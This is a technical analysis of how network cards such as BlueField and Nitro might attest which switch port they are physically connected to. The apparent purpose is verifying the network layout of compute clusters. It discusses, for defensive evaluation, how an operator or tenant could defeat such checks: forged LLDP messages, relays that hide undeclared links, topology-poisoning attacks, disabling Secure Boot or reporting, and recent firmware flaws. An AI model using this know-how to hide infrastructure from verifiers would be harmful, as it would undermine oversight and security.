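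The card's owner also controls what software it accepts. NVIDIA's *Arm OS Secure Boot (Configured from UEFI)* explains how to turn Secure Boot off through the UEFI menu, Redfish or a special update file. The menu's default password is "bluefield". Owners can also replace the keys that NVIDIA installs and sign their own kernel. NVIDIA presents this as a benefit because the owner no longer depends on NVIDIA or Microsoft to sign software. An administrator can also write a new image to the Arm cores from the card's BMC. In a recovery procedure in NVIDIA's *BlueField Troubleshooting Guide*, such an image restores a Secure Boot key as it starts.

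Even if the operator leaves the default keys in place, an administrator can still install an ordinary program that reports a made-up list of neighbours, because Secure Boot checks the kernel and the modules it loads but not ordinary programs.

NVIDIA's boot log shows that firmware security and operating system security are separate. The card in the log is in the "GA Secured" state, in which it accepts only firmware signed by NVIDIA, yet its UEFI Secure Boot is disabled. Entry 8, the hash of the Arm security configuration, might reflect the Secure Boot setting. But NVIDIA does not specify what goes into the hash and provides no reference value, so a verifier cannot rely on this entry.

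### What a signed attachment statement would need

To close the gap, a program on the Arm cores would have to read the link state, and the card would have to measure that program and any software that could interfere with it. The card would also need a signing key that only this program could use, and a certificate connecting that key to the chip's existing chain. A verifier could then follow the signatures from the attachment statement back to L4 and NVIDIA's root.

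A trusted platform module (TPM) is designed for much of this work. It stores keys and has registers that accumulate measurements. When the card starts another piece of software with hash *m*, the TPM updates a register *r* as follows:

*r*<sub>new</sub> = H(*r*<sub>old</sub>, *m*)

The final value depends on all the measurements and their order. The TPM can block the use of a signing key unless the register has the expected value, so a changed kernel or reporting program could not use the key.

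The BlueField-3 already has a firmware TPM, described in NVIDIA's *fTPM over OP-TEE*. It is software that runs in a protected part of the Arm processor, separate from Linux, and an administrator has to enable it in the UEFI menu. The document covers keys, registers and signatures, but it describes no procedure for measuring Linux into the registers at start-up and no certificate connecting the TPM's keys to L4.

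Both missing pieces exist elsewhere. Trusted Firmware-A's *Interaction between Measured Boot and an fTPM (PoC)* describes a proof of concept on open-source Arm firmware, in which a firmware TPM receives a log of the boot measurements and adds them to its registers. NVIDIA already provides the certificate for its own switch tray. Its *TPM Certificates* explains that the tray arrives with an attestation key in its TPM and a certificate chain leading to NVIDIA's root. A BlueField with both pieces could prove which Linux system it had started.

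Restricting the key to one program is harder. The registers describe the whole system, so another program with enough privileges on the same Linux system could use the TPM to sign a false statement. One solution is a sealed Linux image that runs only approved programs and has no administrator login. Another is to run the reporting program in the protected area beside the TPM. But the firmware TPM is the only application NVIDIA currently supports there, and the program would need a way to read the ports without relying on Linux.

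The protected area also depends on Linux for access to storage. In one of NVIDIA's troubleshooting examples, the TPM stops working because a Linux helper process has been killed. An administrator who cannot forge the card's signature could therefore still stop the card from producing one.

Adding port information to the measurements that the card already signs might be simpler. The debug-token entry in the ConnectX tables is a precedent, because it reports a state that can change while the card runs. The firmware that handles the ports is already measured and signed by NVIDIA, and Linux would not be involved. This could also work on SuperNICs, which have no operating system of their own. NVIDIA would have to make the change, and the firmware would still need a reliable way to identify the neighbour.

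### What AWS signs

AWS has introduced three relevant features (dates from *Overview of the AWS Nitro System*, Wilson, 2026). Nitro Enclaves (2020) are isolated environments inside an instance, AWS's term for a customer's rented server. NitroTPM (2022) gives an instance a TPM. EC2 instance attestation (2025) uses NitroTPM to show which software an instance has started. For all three, the Nitro Hypervisor signs the evidence, and the signature can be traced to a root certificate that AWS publishes.

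The signed documents for enclaves and NitroTPM have nearly the same structure. AWS lists their fields in *Verifying the root of trust* and *Validate a NitroTPM Attestation Document*, respectively. Both documents contain the hypervisor module's identifier, a timestamp, the name of the hash function, a set of measurements and the certificates. They can also contain a public key, a nonce and up to 1,024 bytes of the customer's own data.

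| | Nitro Enclaves document | NitroTPM document |
|---|---|---|
| Customer software measured | Enclave image, Linux kernel and application | Boot software, Secure Boot policy and operating system |
| Other measurements | Instance identifier, its access role and the image's signing certificate | Firmware settings and kernel command line |
| Measurement of the Nitro card's firmware | None | None |
| Network port or neighbour | None | None |
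| Field for the customer's own data | Yes | Yes |

The instance identifier names a rented server in AWS's records, and AWS's *Cryptographic attestation* describes the measurement as a hash of that identifier. A customer can use the identifier to restrict a secret to one instance, but not to locate that instance on a particular physical machine or switch.

NitroTPM also does not measure the software that AWS controls. Two registers would normally hold measurements of the earliest boot code, but AWS's *NitroTPM Attestation Document contents* explains that they always contain constant values so that AWS can update this code safely. This suits customers who trust AWS and do not want their checks to fail after each update, but a verifier who distrusts AWS gets no evidence about the software that AWS could most easily change.

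AWS's method for measuring a customer's software could nevertheless help with the BlueField problem. In an AWS machine image called an Attestable AMI, the boot program contains hashes of the software it is allowed to load, and it loads nothing else. A single measurement of the boot program therefore identifies all the code that the instance will run. A BlueField image built this way could include the reporting program and exclude any software that might impersonate it.

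The field for customer data comes even closer to an attachment statement. A program in an enclave could write "port 1 connects to leaf switch L3" in that field, and the hypervisor would sign the whole document. Only code inside the enclave can request the document, so a verifier could establish which program supplied the claim. But the program runs on the customer's side of the Nitro card and has no independent information about the physical cable. The statement would be credible only if the Nitro card supplied the port data and AWS gave the verifier evidence of the card's own firmware.

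## How the card learns which port and neighbour it is connected to

BlueField cards can obtain a neighbour's name and port number through the Link Layer Discovery Protocol (LLDP), and NVIDIA's provisioning software uses this information to match DPUs to switch ports. LLDP messages are unsigned, so an operator can forge them. A cryptographic handshake between the card and the switch would be much stronger evidence, but BlueField software supports only parts of it today. Even a handshake cannot show that the cable runs directly to the switch, though timing measurements can limit how much an operator could hide between the two.

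### LLDP messages on Ethernet

Under LLDP, which is IEEE standard 802.1AB, each device regularly sends a short description of itself over each of its cables. Microchip's *LLDP*, part of a manual for switch software, lists the main fields:

- The chassis ID names the device, often by a MAC address, which is the hardware address of a network port.
- The port ID names the port that sent the message.
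- The time to live sets how long the receiver may keep the information.
- The management address is where administrators can reach the device.

The messages go to a reserved address that standard switches do not forward, so each message should cross only one cable.

NVIDIA's *LLDP in Redfish* gives an example in which the BMC on a BlueField reports that it is connected to port 1/1/5 of an Aruba switch. This reply could supply two fields of an attachment statement, the neighbour's identity and port. But the example covers only the BMC's slow management port, and an administrator can turn LLDP off there with a single command.

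On the fast ports, the BlueField's Linux system can run lldpd, a program that NVIDIA's Ethernet switches also use. According to NVIDIA's *Link Layer Discovery Protocol* page, administrators can set those switches to send messages every 10 to 300 seconds. The receiver keeps the information for a multiple of that interval. With the page's example settings of 100 seconds and a multiple of three, an entry can remain for five minutes after the last message. An attachment statement should therefore include the time of the last message as well as the time of the signature.

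The switch fills in the LLDP fields from settings its administrator controls, and any other device on the cable could send the same message. LLDP is reasonable evidence when the adversary is a tenant who controls only the host, because that tenant cannot change what the switch sends, but it is poor evidence when the adversary is the operator, who can name a second switch L3 so that the card signs the false name.

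### How NVIDIA's provisioning software matches cards to switch ports

NVIDIA Infra Controller (NICo) is software for running bare-metal servers. According to NVIDIA's *DPU Configuration*, it uses LLDP data from each DPU to match the card's uplinks to ports on the top-of-rack (leaf) switches. The DPU agent, a program on the card's Arm cores, handles the data. In one type of installation, a helper program takes a new snapshot of the data every 120 seconds and retries after 30 seconds if that fails. The agent rejects snapshots more than five minutes old.

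NICo therefore already collects much of the information needed for an attachment statement, about 30 times an hour. The agent also checks that the card has working routing sessions with the top-of-rack switches, which is a second sign that the uplinks lead to a functioning network. But the results go to the operator's own controller, and the card does not sign them for anyone else. They also cover only the DPU's ports, so they leave out the back end of a server such as the DGX B200.

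A verifier also needs a plan to compare the observations with. NVIDIA's *RDG for DPF Zero Trust (DPF-ZT) with HBN Service v26_4* (2026) is an installation guide for BlueField-3 cards in servers whose hosts the operator does not trust. It includes a simple plan, a table that assigns the first server to ports 3 and 4 of the fast switch and the second to ports 5 and 6. The operator writes this table, and LLDP can show whether the cables match it.

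Switches can provide similar information. NVIDIA has a tool that collects LLDP data from switch ports and can search the network for a given MAC address. Dell switches locate servers using LLDP messages from each server's management controller. A verifier could compare these records with the cards' statements, although the same operator may control both the switches and the cards.

### InfiniBand node and port identifiers

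Many NVIDIA clusters use InfiniBand for their back-end networks, where LLDP is little help. According to NVIDIA's *Link Layer Discovery Protocol* page, its InfiniBand switches support LLDP only on their management ports.

On InfiniBand, a program called the subnet manager discovers the network by sending management queries along a chosen route, one link further each time. The device at the end of the route replies with its node and port identifiers and the number of the port on which the query arrived. A query sent one link from a card would therefore identify the leaf switch and the port at the other end of the cable.

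The identifiers, 64-bit numbers known as GUIDs, are not secure. Oracle ran into this problem when it built InfiniBand clusters of GB200 systems for bare-metal tenants. A tenant with full control of the host can change the GUID of an InfiniBand card, and could use this to impersonate a card in another customer's cluster. The subnet manager might then detect the duplicate and disable both the tenant's card and the other customer's.

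Oracle's manufacturing teams record the GUIDs of all the switches and host cards at the factory. Oracle combines this list with the planned cabling to produce a file that describes every link. Each entry contains a switch's GUID and port number, the neighbour's GUID, port number and type, and the expected link state. The subnet manager compares the real network with the file and disables any link that does not match. If a copied GUID appears on the wrong port, only that port loses its connection.

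This is the closest working system to a full set of attachment statements, and it acts on mismatches automatically. It protects Oracle and its customers from a dishonest tenant, but Oracle both writes the file and runs the subnet manager, so an outside verifier would still have to take Oracle's word for the result.

Oracle also gives each device its own 64-bit management key, which changes daily, and the device ignores attempts to change its settings without that key. The card's firmware prevents the host from sending subnet management packets, so a tenant cannot impersonate the subnet manager, but a reporting program on the host could not query the leaf switch either. The card's firmware or the subnet manager would have to supply the information. The management keys would not help an outsider check it, because they control access to devices and do not sign the replies.

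### Serial numbers in cables and transceivers

Most high-speed cables and optical transceivers contain a small memory chip that stores the manufacturer's name, part number and serial number. The card can read this memory through the contacts in its socket, without involving the neighbour. NVIDIA's diagnostic tools for its network cards already read it.

Whether a serial number helps identify the neighbour depends on the type of cable. A copper cable with fixed plugs usually has the same serial number, or a matching pair, in its two plugs. If card A and switch L3 report the same number, the cable probably connects them. An optical link often has a separate transceiver at each end, joined by a plain fibre with no memory chip. In that case, the serial number the card reads identifies only the transceiver at its own end.

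The memory chip does not sign its contents, and people with suitable equipment can rewrite them. An operator could make two different cables report the same serial number, or keep the original plugs and add a device between them. Serial numbers are more useful for noticing changes. If an inspector recorded them during installation, a later change would show that someone had replaced a cable or transceiver. The memory chip in a fixed cable also stores the cable's nominal length, which a timing test can use.

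### A cryptographic handshake with the switch

Three IEEE standards together could let a card check the identity of its neighbour. Under 802.1X, a switch port carries no ordinary traffic until the device on the cable has logged in. The 802.1AR standard defines a certificate that a manufacturer installs in a device to identify it. MACsec encrypts and authenticates the traffic on a single link. A card and a switch could use them as follows:

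1. The card's port starts up, and the switch accepts only login messages from it.
2. The card and the switch exchange certificates, and each proves that it holds the matching private key.
3. Both derive a shared secret from this exchange and use it to agree on session keys.
4. Each later frame, the unit of data on Ethernet, contains a packet number and an authentication code made with a session key. The receiver discards any frame that someone has altered, inserted or replayed.

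The card then has proof that the holder of a particular private key is reachable through its port. MACsec tests this again with every frame. If a technician moved the cable to another switch, the new switch would lack the session key, and traffic would stop until that switch completed a handshake with its own certificate.

However, the proof may not identify the right device. In a common 802.1X arrangement, the switch passes login messages to a central authentication server, and the card checks the server's certificate. That certificate identifies the organisation whose network the card has joined, but not the switch it is connected to. To support an attachment statement, the leaf switch would need its own certificate and would have to take part in the handshake directly.

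The certificate also identifies the switch but not the port. The switch could send its port number in an LLDP message protected by MACsec, so nobody else on the cable could change it, but the verifier would still rely on the switch's software to report the number correctly.

Skowyra, Xu and colleagues point out in *Effective Topology Tampering Attacks and Defenses in Software-Defined Networks* that 802.1X on its own does not cryptographically bind a device's MAC address to the credentials it used to log in. A device with a valid login could therefore use another device's address.

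### Support for the handshake today

Oracle already requires hosts to log in through 802.1X before they can reach the back-end networks of its Ethernet GPU clusters, though not its InfiniBand ones. But the login software runs on the host. Oracle's *Enabling GPU metrics with the OCA HPC plugin* instructs customers to check that the server is running one copy of wpa_supplicant, the usual Linux program for 802.1X, for each back-end interface. The login is therefore evidence about the host's credentials, not about a key inside the network card.

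NVIDIA supports several parts of a handshake on its cards:

- ConnectX-7 and later hardware can encrypt and check MACsec traffic, but NVIDIA's *MACsec Full Offload* describes this support as "alpha level only". In its example, an administrator enters the same keys on both machines, so the cards do not check each other's identity.
- NVIDIA's *Changes and New Features* (2025) adds an option for the virtual switch in its DOCA software to forward 802.1X packets to Linux, where a login program could handle them.
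- The usual Linux login program can agree on MACsec keys automatically. AlmaLinux, a Linux distribution, has also added a patch to its version that supports MACsec in network hardware.

An engineer could probably combine these parts on a BlueField-3, whose built-in network hardware is from the ConnectX-7 generation. But NVIDIA does not describe an 802.1X login that uses a key certified by the card's permanent L4 certificate. Unless the login key is certified this way, an operator might be able to copy it to a different device. The switch would also need a protected key, since a false neighbour could otherwise use a copy of the switch's credentials.

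### Relays between two honest devices

Suppose card A and switch B both follow the protocol correctly, and the operator puts a device C between them. C relays every message between A and B unchanged. The certificates are genuine and the signatures are valid, so the handshake succeeds even though no cable runs directly from A to B.

*Secure Neighbor Discovery in Wireless Networks* (Poturalski, Papadimitratos and Hubaux, 2008) explains that authentication can establish who created a message, but not which device transmitted it over the final link. The paper is about radio networks, where a relay can make two distant devices appear to be in direct contact, but the same argument applies to a cable.

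A relay is most serious for a verifier when it sends different messages to different switches. It could pass the login and LLDP messages to the declared switch L3 but send the server's training traffic to an undeclared switch. The card would then report L3 as its neighbour while the server's GPUs exchanged data with a hidden cluster.

MACsec prevents this deception if the card and L3 protect their keys and the card refuses all unprotected traffic. The undeclared switch would not have the session key, so it could not read the card's frames, and the card would discard the switch's frames. The verifier would need evidence that an administrator had not turned MACsec off or exempted some types of traffic. The card's current signed measurements do not clearly provide this evidence.

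A relay that forwards every MACsec frame to L3 is much less useful for hiding a cluster. Its operator can count, delay or drop frames but cannot read them or add new ones. The GPUs' traffic still reaches the declared switch. The relay can mainly hide distance, so a verifier might believe that a server was in the same room as its switch when it was in another building.

The handshake alone cannot rule out a dishonest switch. Poturalski and colleagues require correct results only when both neighbours follow the protocol, because dishonest devices can share their keys. If an operator extracted L3's key and copied it to an undeclared switch, the card could not use the handshake to tell the two apart. Even a genuine L3 could forward the traffic to an undeclared cluster through another port, and the card could not observe this forwarding.

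### Research on forged links

The best experimental evidence on false neighbours comes from software-defined networking (SDN), in which a central program called a controller manages many switches. The controller needs a map of the links and usually builds it with LLDP messages:

1. The controller sends an LLDP message to switch A with an instruction to transmit it from port 2.
2. Switch B receives the message on port 1 and has no forwarding rule for it.
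3. B returns the message to the controller and includes the number of the port on which it arrived.
4. The controller records a link between A's port 2 and B's port 1.

An early defence called TopoGuard signs LLDP messages. Skowyra and colleagues defeated it by having two compromised servers relay the messages to each other over a separate wireless network. The relay left the messages unchanged, so their signatures remained valid and the controller accepted a link that did not exist. *sOFTDP* (2017) concludes that keyed hashes, another way to authenticate LLDP messages, do not prevent this attack either.

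An attacker who can configure the switches can falsify the controller's map of the network without extra equipment. *Manipulating OpenFlow Link Discovery Packet Forwarding for Topology Poisoning* (Chen, La Porta and colleagues, 2024) presents an attack called Marionette, which adds forwarding rules to genuine switches. A switch in the middle of a route then passes the discovery message to the next switch instead of returning it to the controller, so that switch disappears from that part of the controller's map.

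Marionette worked against five open-source controllers and nine discovery protocols. In one test on a 36-node network with a common data-centre layout, the false map was 92 percent similar to the real one, yet it caused over 60 percent more traffic flows to pass an eavesdropping point. For a card, the equivalent would be a leaf switch that forwarded an LLDP message from a more distant switch. An operator could do this without breaking into anything, because it can already change the switch's forwarding rules.

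*Rethinking Software-Defined Networking Link Discovery with Dynamic Randomization* (Chen, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) found that all five controllers and all ten discovery protocols it studied were vulnerable to at least one type of forged link. Of the earlier defences it compared, only SPHINX and SPV detected a relay by a malicious switch. SPHINX compares the switches' traffic counts with the expected routes, and SPV sends test messages through suspicious links, but neither detected Marionette.

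The ChameleonDisc protocol makes discovery messages hard to recognise. It sends ordinary LLDP messages as decoys, along with messages whose fields are all random and others that look like normal network traffic. The controller records where it sent each message and compares the results, which contradict each other if a relay forwards only the LLDP messages. On a network with 252 links, the protocol took a median of 4.06 seconds to detect a malicious relay and increased average processor use by 13 percentage points.

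ChameleonDisc assumes that the main controller is trustworthy, but in an AI cluster the controller would belong to the operator. A card and a switch that both have attested software could still use the idea by exchanging test messages that a relay cannot tell apart from training traffic. However, MACsec already applies the same check to every frame, and a relay that forwards everything would also forward the disguised tests. Detecting such a relay requires a physical measurement, most obviously of time.

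### What timing can prove

A signal takes time to travel along a cable, and a relay usually adds more delay. Poturalski and colleagues worked out when a device can use this delay to prove that it has a direct neighbour. If *R* is the greatest distance at which devices should accept each other as neighbours, and *v* is the speed of the signal, the longest legitimate travel time is *R*/*v*.

If a relay can add less than *R*/*v* of delay, no protocol based only on time can reliably detect it, even with perfect clocks and any form of cryptography. The proof compares two arrangements. In the first, A and B are direct neighbours at a fairly large distance. In the second, they are closer together but communicate through a relay, whose delay makes up for the shorter distance. Each device receives the same messages at the same times in both arrangements, so it cannot tell which one it is in.

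If every relay adds a delay of more than *R*/*v*, a simple protocol works. A sends an authenticated message that contains its sending time, and B accepts A as a neighbour only if the message arrives within *R*/*v* of that time. *Towards Provable Secure Neighbor Discovery in Wireless Networks* (2008) extends the proofs to challenge-response protocols, in which one device sends a question and measures the time until the answer arrives. These protocols suit a card and a switch because only one device's clock has to measure the interval.

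For a cable, *R* can be the greatest length that the verifier permits. A signal takes about 5 nanoseconds to travel one metre, so a limit of 10 metres gives *R*/*v* = 50 nanoseconds. A relay that adds 30 nanoseconds could escape detection if the operator used only 4 metres of cable, because the total delay would be 4 × 5 + 30 = 50 nanoseconds, the same as for a direct 10-metre cable.

The verifier can detect faster relays by using the positions of the devices. Poturalski and colleagues show that protocols with location information can work even if relays are almost instantaneous. Suppose an inspector measures 8 metres between the card's socket and the switch's socket. A signal in an ordinary cable would take at least 40 nanoseconds to cover that distance, so a relay could add at most 10 nanoseconds without exceeding the 50-nanosecond limit. An operator could gain time by using a faster medium.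 Light in air covers 8 metres in about 27 nanoseconds, which would leave 23 for the relay.

### A worked example for a 10-metre cable

In a challenge-response test, the card sends a random number to the switch and measures the time until it receives the response. For a cable of length *L* in metres, the result in nanoseconds is approximately

*T* = 2 × 5 × *L* + *p*

where *p* is the time that the switch takes to respond. The table leaves out *p* and compares a direct 10-metre cable with two alternatives. It uses Oracle's figure of about 500 nanoseconds for an InfiniBand switch to pass on a message, which counts twice because the response has to return.

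| Path between the card and the declared switch | Cable delay | Extra switch delay | Round trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 metres of cable | 100 ns | 0 | 100 ns |
| 110 metres of cable | 1,100 ns | 0 | 1,100 ns |
| 10 metres of cable with one extra switch | 100 ns | 1,000 ns | 1,100 ns |

Without counting processing time, an extra switch or 100 metres of additional cable would each multiply the expected round trip by 11. Including processing time makes the test harder.

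Because *p* varies, each 10 nanoseconds of uncertainty in *p* adds one metre of uncertainty to the cable length. A variation of 1,000 nanoseconds could hide the whole effect of the extra switch, and the variation could easily be larger than that if software on the card and the switch handled the messages.

The SDN experiments used much coarser measurements. Skowyra and colleagues added a latency check to TopoGuard to make TopoGuard+. In an emulated network whose ordinary links had a delay of 5 milliseconds, a false link through a slow outside channel took 22 milliseconds. The alarm threshold was 14 milliseconds, and the system detected all the false links. But a signal can travel through 1,800 kilometres of cable in the 9 milliseconds between the ordinary delay and the threshold. Skowyra and colleagues also explicitly excluded relays with specialised forwarding hardware, which an operator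 would use in a data centre. *Real-time Link Verification in Software-Defined Networks*, by Soltani, Shojafar and colleagues, later described a latency attack that bypasses both TopoGuard and TopoGuard+.

Network hardware can time messages much more accurately by recording when they pass through the port. The switch reports when the request arrived and when the response left, and the card subtracts the difference from the round-trip time. Under good conditions, this can reduce the uncertainty to tens of nanoseconds, or a few metres of cable. The card has to rely on the reported times, so the test works only if the switch has not falsified them.

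Heavy traffic can make timing much less accurate. ATIS (2025), a telecommunications standards organisation, reports that hardware timestamps are accurate to within one microsecond under light to moderate load, but 100 to 1,000 times less accurate during short bursts of traffic. It cites a measurement in which delays through ordinary switches varied by 360 microseconds to one millisecond when queues formed. In a round-trip test, 360 microseconds corresponds to 36 kilometres of cable. A test over one cable should be more accurate because the messages do not cross a chain of switches. The card could also repeat the test many times and keep the shortest result. Queues can only add time, so a single fast response sets an upper limit on the distance.

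The response also has to be quick and hard to forge. The question should include a fresh random number, because a relay could obtain the answer to a predictable question early and make the cable seem shorter. Computing a digital signature takes far longer than the 100-nanosecond round trip, and the time may vary, so the switch can send a simple response immediately and sign a record of the exchange afterwards.

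BlueField software has some of the features needed to check for relays. NVIDIA's Firefly service synchronises clocks using the Precision Time Protocol (PTP), and the *DOCA SDK Documentation* lists full support for a PTP security extension, which can authenticate timing messages. NVIDIA does not describe using Firefly to check for relays, and authentication alone would not stop a relay from delaying genuine messages.

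A timing test with an uncertainty of 100 nanoseconds could expose an ordinary switch or 100 metres of extra cable on a 10-metre link. It could easily miss an optical switch, which redirects light without decoding it and adds little delay beyond that of the fibre inside it. If the operator later used that switch to connect the card to an undeclared neighbour, the MACsec session would fail and the card could report the interruption, even though the timing test had found nothing unusual.

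## How far the card is isolated from the host and from the operator

A tenant who controls the host has little power over AWS's Nitro cards, and little over a BlueField once the operator has turned on its zero-trust mode. Software flaws can weaken this protection, and in July 2026 NVIDIA disclosed three that could have let a tenant run code on its network cards. Neither product protects a verifier from the operator. The operator of a BlueField can install a program that reports false neighbours, and AWS writes, signs and installs the software on its own cards.

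### BlueField in its default mode

A BlueField normally runs in DPU mode, in which its Arm cores control the network hardware. NVIDIA's *Modes of Operation* explains that the host's driver cannot load until the Arm cores have configured the card, and no traffic reaches the host until the card's virtual switch is running.

The card is less protected than the traffic. In DPU mode, NVIDIA expects the data centre's administrator and the host's administrator to manage the card, and on a bare-metal server the tenant is the host's administrator. The host can reach the registers of the card's Arm processor through a connection called RShim. The tenant can use RShim to restart the Arm cores or load a new software image, which could include a false reporting program.

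The tenant can also put the card in NIC mode by changing two settings from the host and cycling the power. On a BlueField-3, this prevents the Arm operating system from starting, so the tenant would disable the witness without losing the network link.

### Zero-trust mode

Zero-trust mode closes these routes. An administrator can turn it on from the Arm cores, with options that restrict the host as follows:

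- The host loses the RShim connection.
- It cannot write new firmware to the card.
- It cannot make itself the owner of a network port.
- It cannot read the physical port's traffic counters.
- It cannot use the tracer, a diagnostic tool.

The card's BMC offers a similar control. NVIDIA's *NIC Subsystem Management* lists 13 settings that change when an administrator moves the host from "Privileged", the default, to "Restricted". A restricted host also cannot reset the network hardware or change the settings of the card's internal processor, which probably include the ones for NIC mode.

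A verifier should ask for all 13 settings, not just the overall label, because individual permissions take precedence when the two conflict. The software refuses to apply the "Restricted" label while any of six permissions is explicitly enabled, but permission to change host parameters is not one of the six.

The BMC's reply about these settings is also unsigned. None of the BlueField-3's 11 signed measurements clearly covers the host's privilege level. The hash of the NIC security configuration might include it, but NVIDIA publishes no expected value for that hash. A verifier would therefore have to take the operator's word that a card was in zero-trust mode.

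Two main paths to the card remain, one to the Arm cores and one to the BMC. NVIDIA's *RDG for DPF Zero Trust (DPF-ZT) with HBN and Argus DPU Services* (2026), an installation guide for servers with untrusted hosts, describes a setup in which all management traffic uses a separate network. On a BlueField-3, the Arm cores' management port and the BMC share one 1-gigabit link to that network. An internal channel also connects the Arm cores to the BMC. It is on by default, but NVIDIA has added an option to disable it. A tenant who broke into the Arm cores might try to reach the BMC through this channel.

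The same guide explains how to install Argus, a service that lets the card read parts of the host's memory and identify the programs running there. The host has no access to the card's management software, which is useful for a witness that has to resist tampering by a tenant.

Restricting the host's access to a BlueField does not restrict its access to the ConnectX cards on the back-end links of a DGX B200 or GB200. Astra, where available, moves those cards' settings out of the tenant's reach.

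### Flaws that could let a tenant into the card

Zero-trust mode blocks only the routes NVIDIA provides deliberately. The tenant still sends commands and packets to the card, and a bug in the code that handles them can give the tenant another way in. The table lists relevant flaws from 2025 and 2026, with severity scored on a common scale from 0 to 10.

| Disclosed | Identifier | Part affected | Access the attacker needs | Possible result | Severity |
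|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | CVE-2025-23256 | BlueField management interface | Local access | Changed configuration | High |
| October 2025 | CVE-2025-23299 | BlueField and ConnectX management interface | High privileges | Code runs on the device | 6.7, medium |
| July 2026 | CVE-2025-23350 and CVE-2025-23351 | BlueField and ConnectX command interface | A virtual function | Code runs on the device | 9.0, critical |
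| July 2026 | CVE-2026-65094 | BlueField-3 VIRTIO-Net | An ordinary account in a virtual machine | Attacker's code runs | 9.0, critical |

The UAE Cyber Security Council attributes the September 2025 flaw to incorrect authorisation, and heise online's *Nvidia security vulnerabilities* called it the most dangerous in that bulletin. The October flaw, described in *CVE-2025-23299* (2025) by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, is less useful to a tenant because exploiting it requires high privileges.

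The July 2026 flaws are more serious. A virtual function is a share of a network card that a virtual machine can use as if it were a separate card. According to Lutra Security's *CVE-2025-23350* (2026), a user with a virtual function could send crafted input that makes the device write outside the intended area of memory. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23351* (2026) gives the same description of a second flaw. Both flaws affect ConnectX as well as BlueField, so they matter for back-end links too.

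The third flaw is in VIRTIO-Net, software that gives virtual machines a standard type of network adapter. Cyber Security News' *NVIDIA BlueField Vulnerability Enables Code Execution Attacks* reports that NVIDIA found the flaw itself and knew of no attacks that used it. AhnLab's *Security Update Advisory for NVIDIA (Networking Bluefield ConnectX) Products* (2026) dates the patches to 28 July.

Attestation might not expose such an attack. The card measures its firmware as it starts, so code that enters later through a bug does not change the hash. The attacker would not need the signing key either, because they could give the reporting program false port information and let the card sign it.

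The measurements help a verifier find unpatched cards, because each firmware version has its own hash. For example, BlueField and ConnectX firmware older than 46.3008 in the main release series is vulnerable to CVE-2025-23350, so the verifier could reject it. VIRTIO-Net has separate version numbers, so the firmware hash probably does not show whether VIRTIO-Net is up to date.

Server manufacturers can also take time to pass on patches. Dell's *DSA-2026-121*, which covers the October 2025 flaw in ConnectX cards, did not appear until 2026. A verifier who rejected old firmware immediately would also reject honest operators who were waiting for their supplier's patch.

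The switch at the other end of the cable can also have flaws. AhnLab's *NVIDIA (Triton Inference Server) Product Security Update Recommendation for August 2026* (2026) lists a high-severity flaw in how NVIDIA's Cumulus Linux switch software processes LLDP messages. A tenant who gained control of a card might be able to use such a flaw to attack the switch the card is supposed to identify.

### Nitro's protection against a tenant

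AWS keeps the Nitro cards logically separate from the host in every Nitro server, without relying on an optional mode. The cards still share an enclosure, a power supply and a PCIe connection with the host. A private network connects the cards to each other and to the server's BMC, if the server has one.

Another component, the Nitro Security Chip, sits on the main board and intercepts attempts to write to the memory that stores firmware. On a bare-metal server, it prevents the tenant from changing the firmware beneath the operating system. It also takes part when the server starts:

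1. The Nitro Controller, the main Nitro card, runs the read-only code in its own chip. That code begins a series of checks on the controller's firmware.
2. If the firmware is unchanged, keys protected by a TPM decrypt the data needed to continue. If it has changed, the data remains encrypted and AWS removes the server from service.
3. The controller checks the firmware of the main board and the BMC. Meanwhile, the Security Chip prevents the host's processors and the BMC from starting.
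4. The Security Chip releases them, and the host starts.

A tenant therefore cannot leave altered firmware for the controller to accept at the next restart.

The controller also never opens a connection to AWS's management systems. AWS's *Passive communications design* explains that the controller waits for authenticated commands and replies to them. Even logs and performance figures stay on the card until the management systems request them. If a tenant broke into the card and tried to contact another system, the unexpected connection would trigger an alarm.

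Under this rule, a regulator could request an attachment statement from a Nitro Controller by sending a nonce, but AWS would have to pass on the request and the reply. A continuous stream of evidence to an outside subscriber would not fit the present design.

AWS has also proved mathematically that the code handling the controller's network commands has no memory-safety errors, whatever input it receives. The bug in NVIDIA's command interface, an out-of-bounds write, is an error of this kind. AWS's proof covers commands from the management network, but not everything a tenant can send to a Nitro card over PCIe.

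### Administrators of BlueField cards

In NVIDIA's zero-trust mode, the host is untrusted, but the data centre's administrator keeps full control of the card through the Arm cores and the BMC. The table compares the powers of the companies involved.

| Power | BlueField | Nitro |
|---|---|---|
| Sign the card's firmware | NVIDIA | AWS |
| Sign the card's operating system | NVIDIA or Microsoft by default, or the operator after adding a key | AWS |
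| Install software | Operator | AWS |
| Change settings | Operator | AWS |
| Certify the card's identity key | NVIDIA | AWS, if it offered such a certificate |
| Deliver a statement to the verifier | Operator | AWS |

The main restriction on a BlueField's operator, listed in the first row, is that the start-up checks in NVIDIA's *Secure Boot* prevent operators from replacing the card's firmware with one of their own.

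The operating system is much easier to replace. NVIDIA's *UEFI Secure Boot* explains that a new card contains an NVIDIA certificate and a Microsoft certificate. The card will generally start any suitable operating system whose boot loader Microsoft has signed, so an operator can install a different version of Linux without changing the keys or turning off Secure Boot.

Adding the operator's own key requires access to each card's console, which is slow in a large data centre. Turning off Secure Boot is quicker, because an administrator just sends one request to the BMC and restarts the Arm system twice.

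The administrator can also control many cards at once. NVIDIA's installation guide requires every card under the same management system to have the same BMC root password. That system installs software on the cards automatically, so the operator could put a falsified reporting program on a thousand cards with little more effort than on one.

Alternatively, the operator could stop a BlueField-3's reports by switching it to NIC mode, which takes a command to the BMC and a power cycle. The network link still works in this mode, so the need for a working link ensures that the card remains in the server, but not that its reporting program runs.

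Security models for cloud products may not treat denial of service as an attack. *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2024), a guide by the security company Trail of Bits, assumes that the attacker controls the server instance from which a customer started an enclave. The guide mostly disregards denial of service by that instance, because the instance can always shut down the enclave. A verifier of network connections can't disregard it, because a card that isn't reporting might have an undeclared link.

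The verifier could take over some of the operator's powers, such as holding the private key that signs the card's operating system. NVIDIA's update tool would then install a new key only with a signature from the existing one. But anyone with the BMC password could still turn off Secure Boot, so the verifier would need to control that password too.

Few operators would accept this, because the password gives access to settings that affect their customers' traffic, and they would need the verifier's help to install urgent patches like those of July 2026. A separate device built for verification could avoid this conflict.

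### AWS as designer, operator and signer

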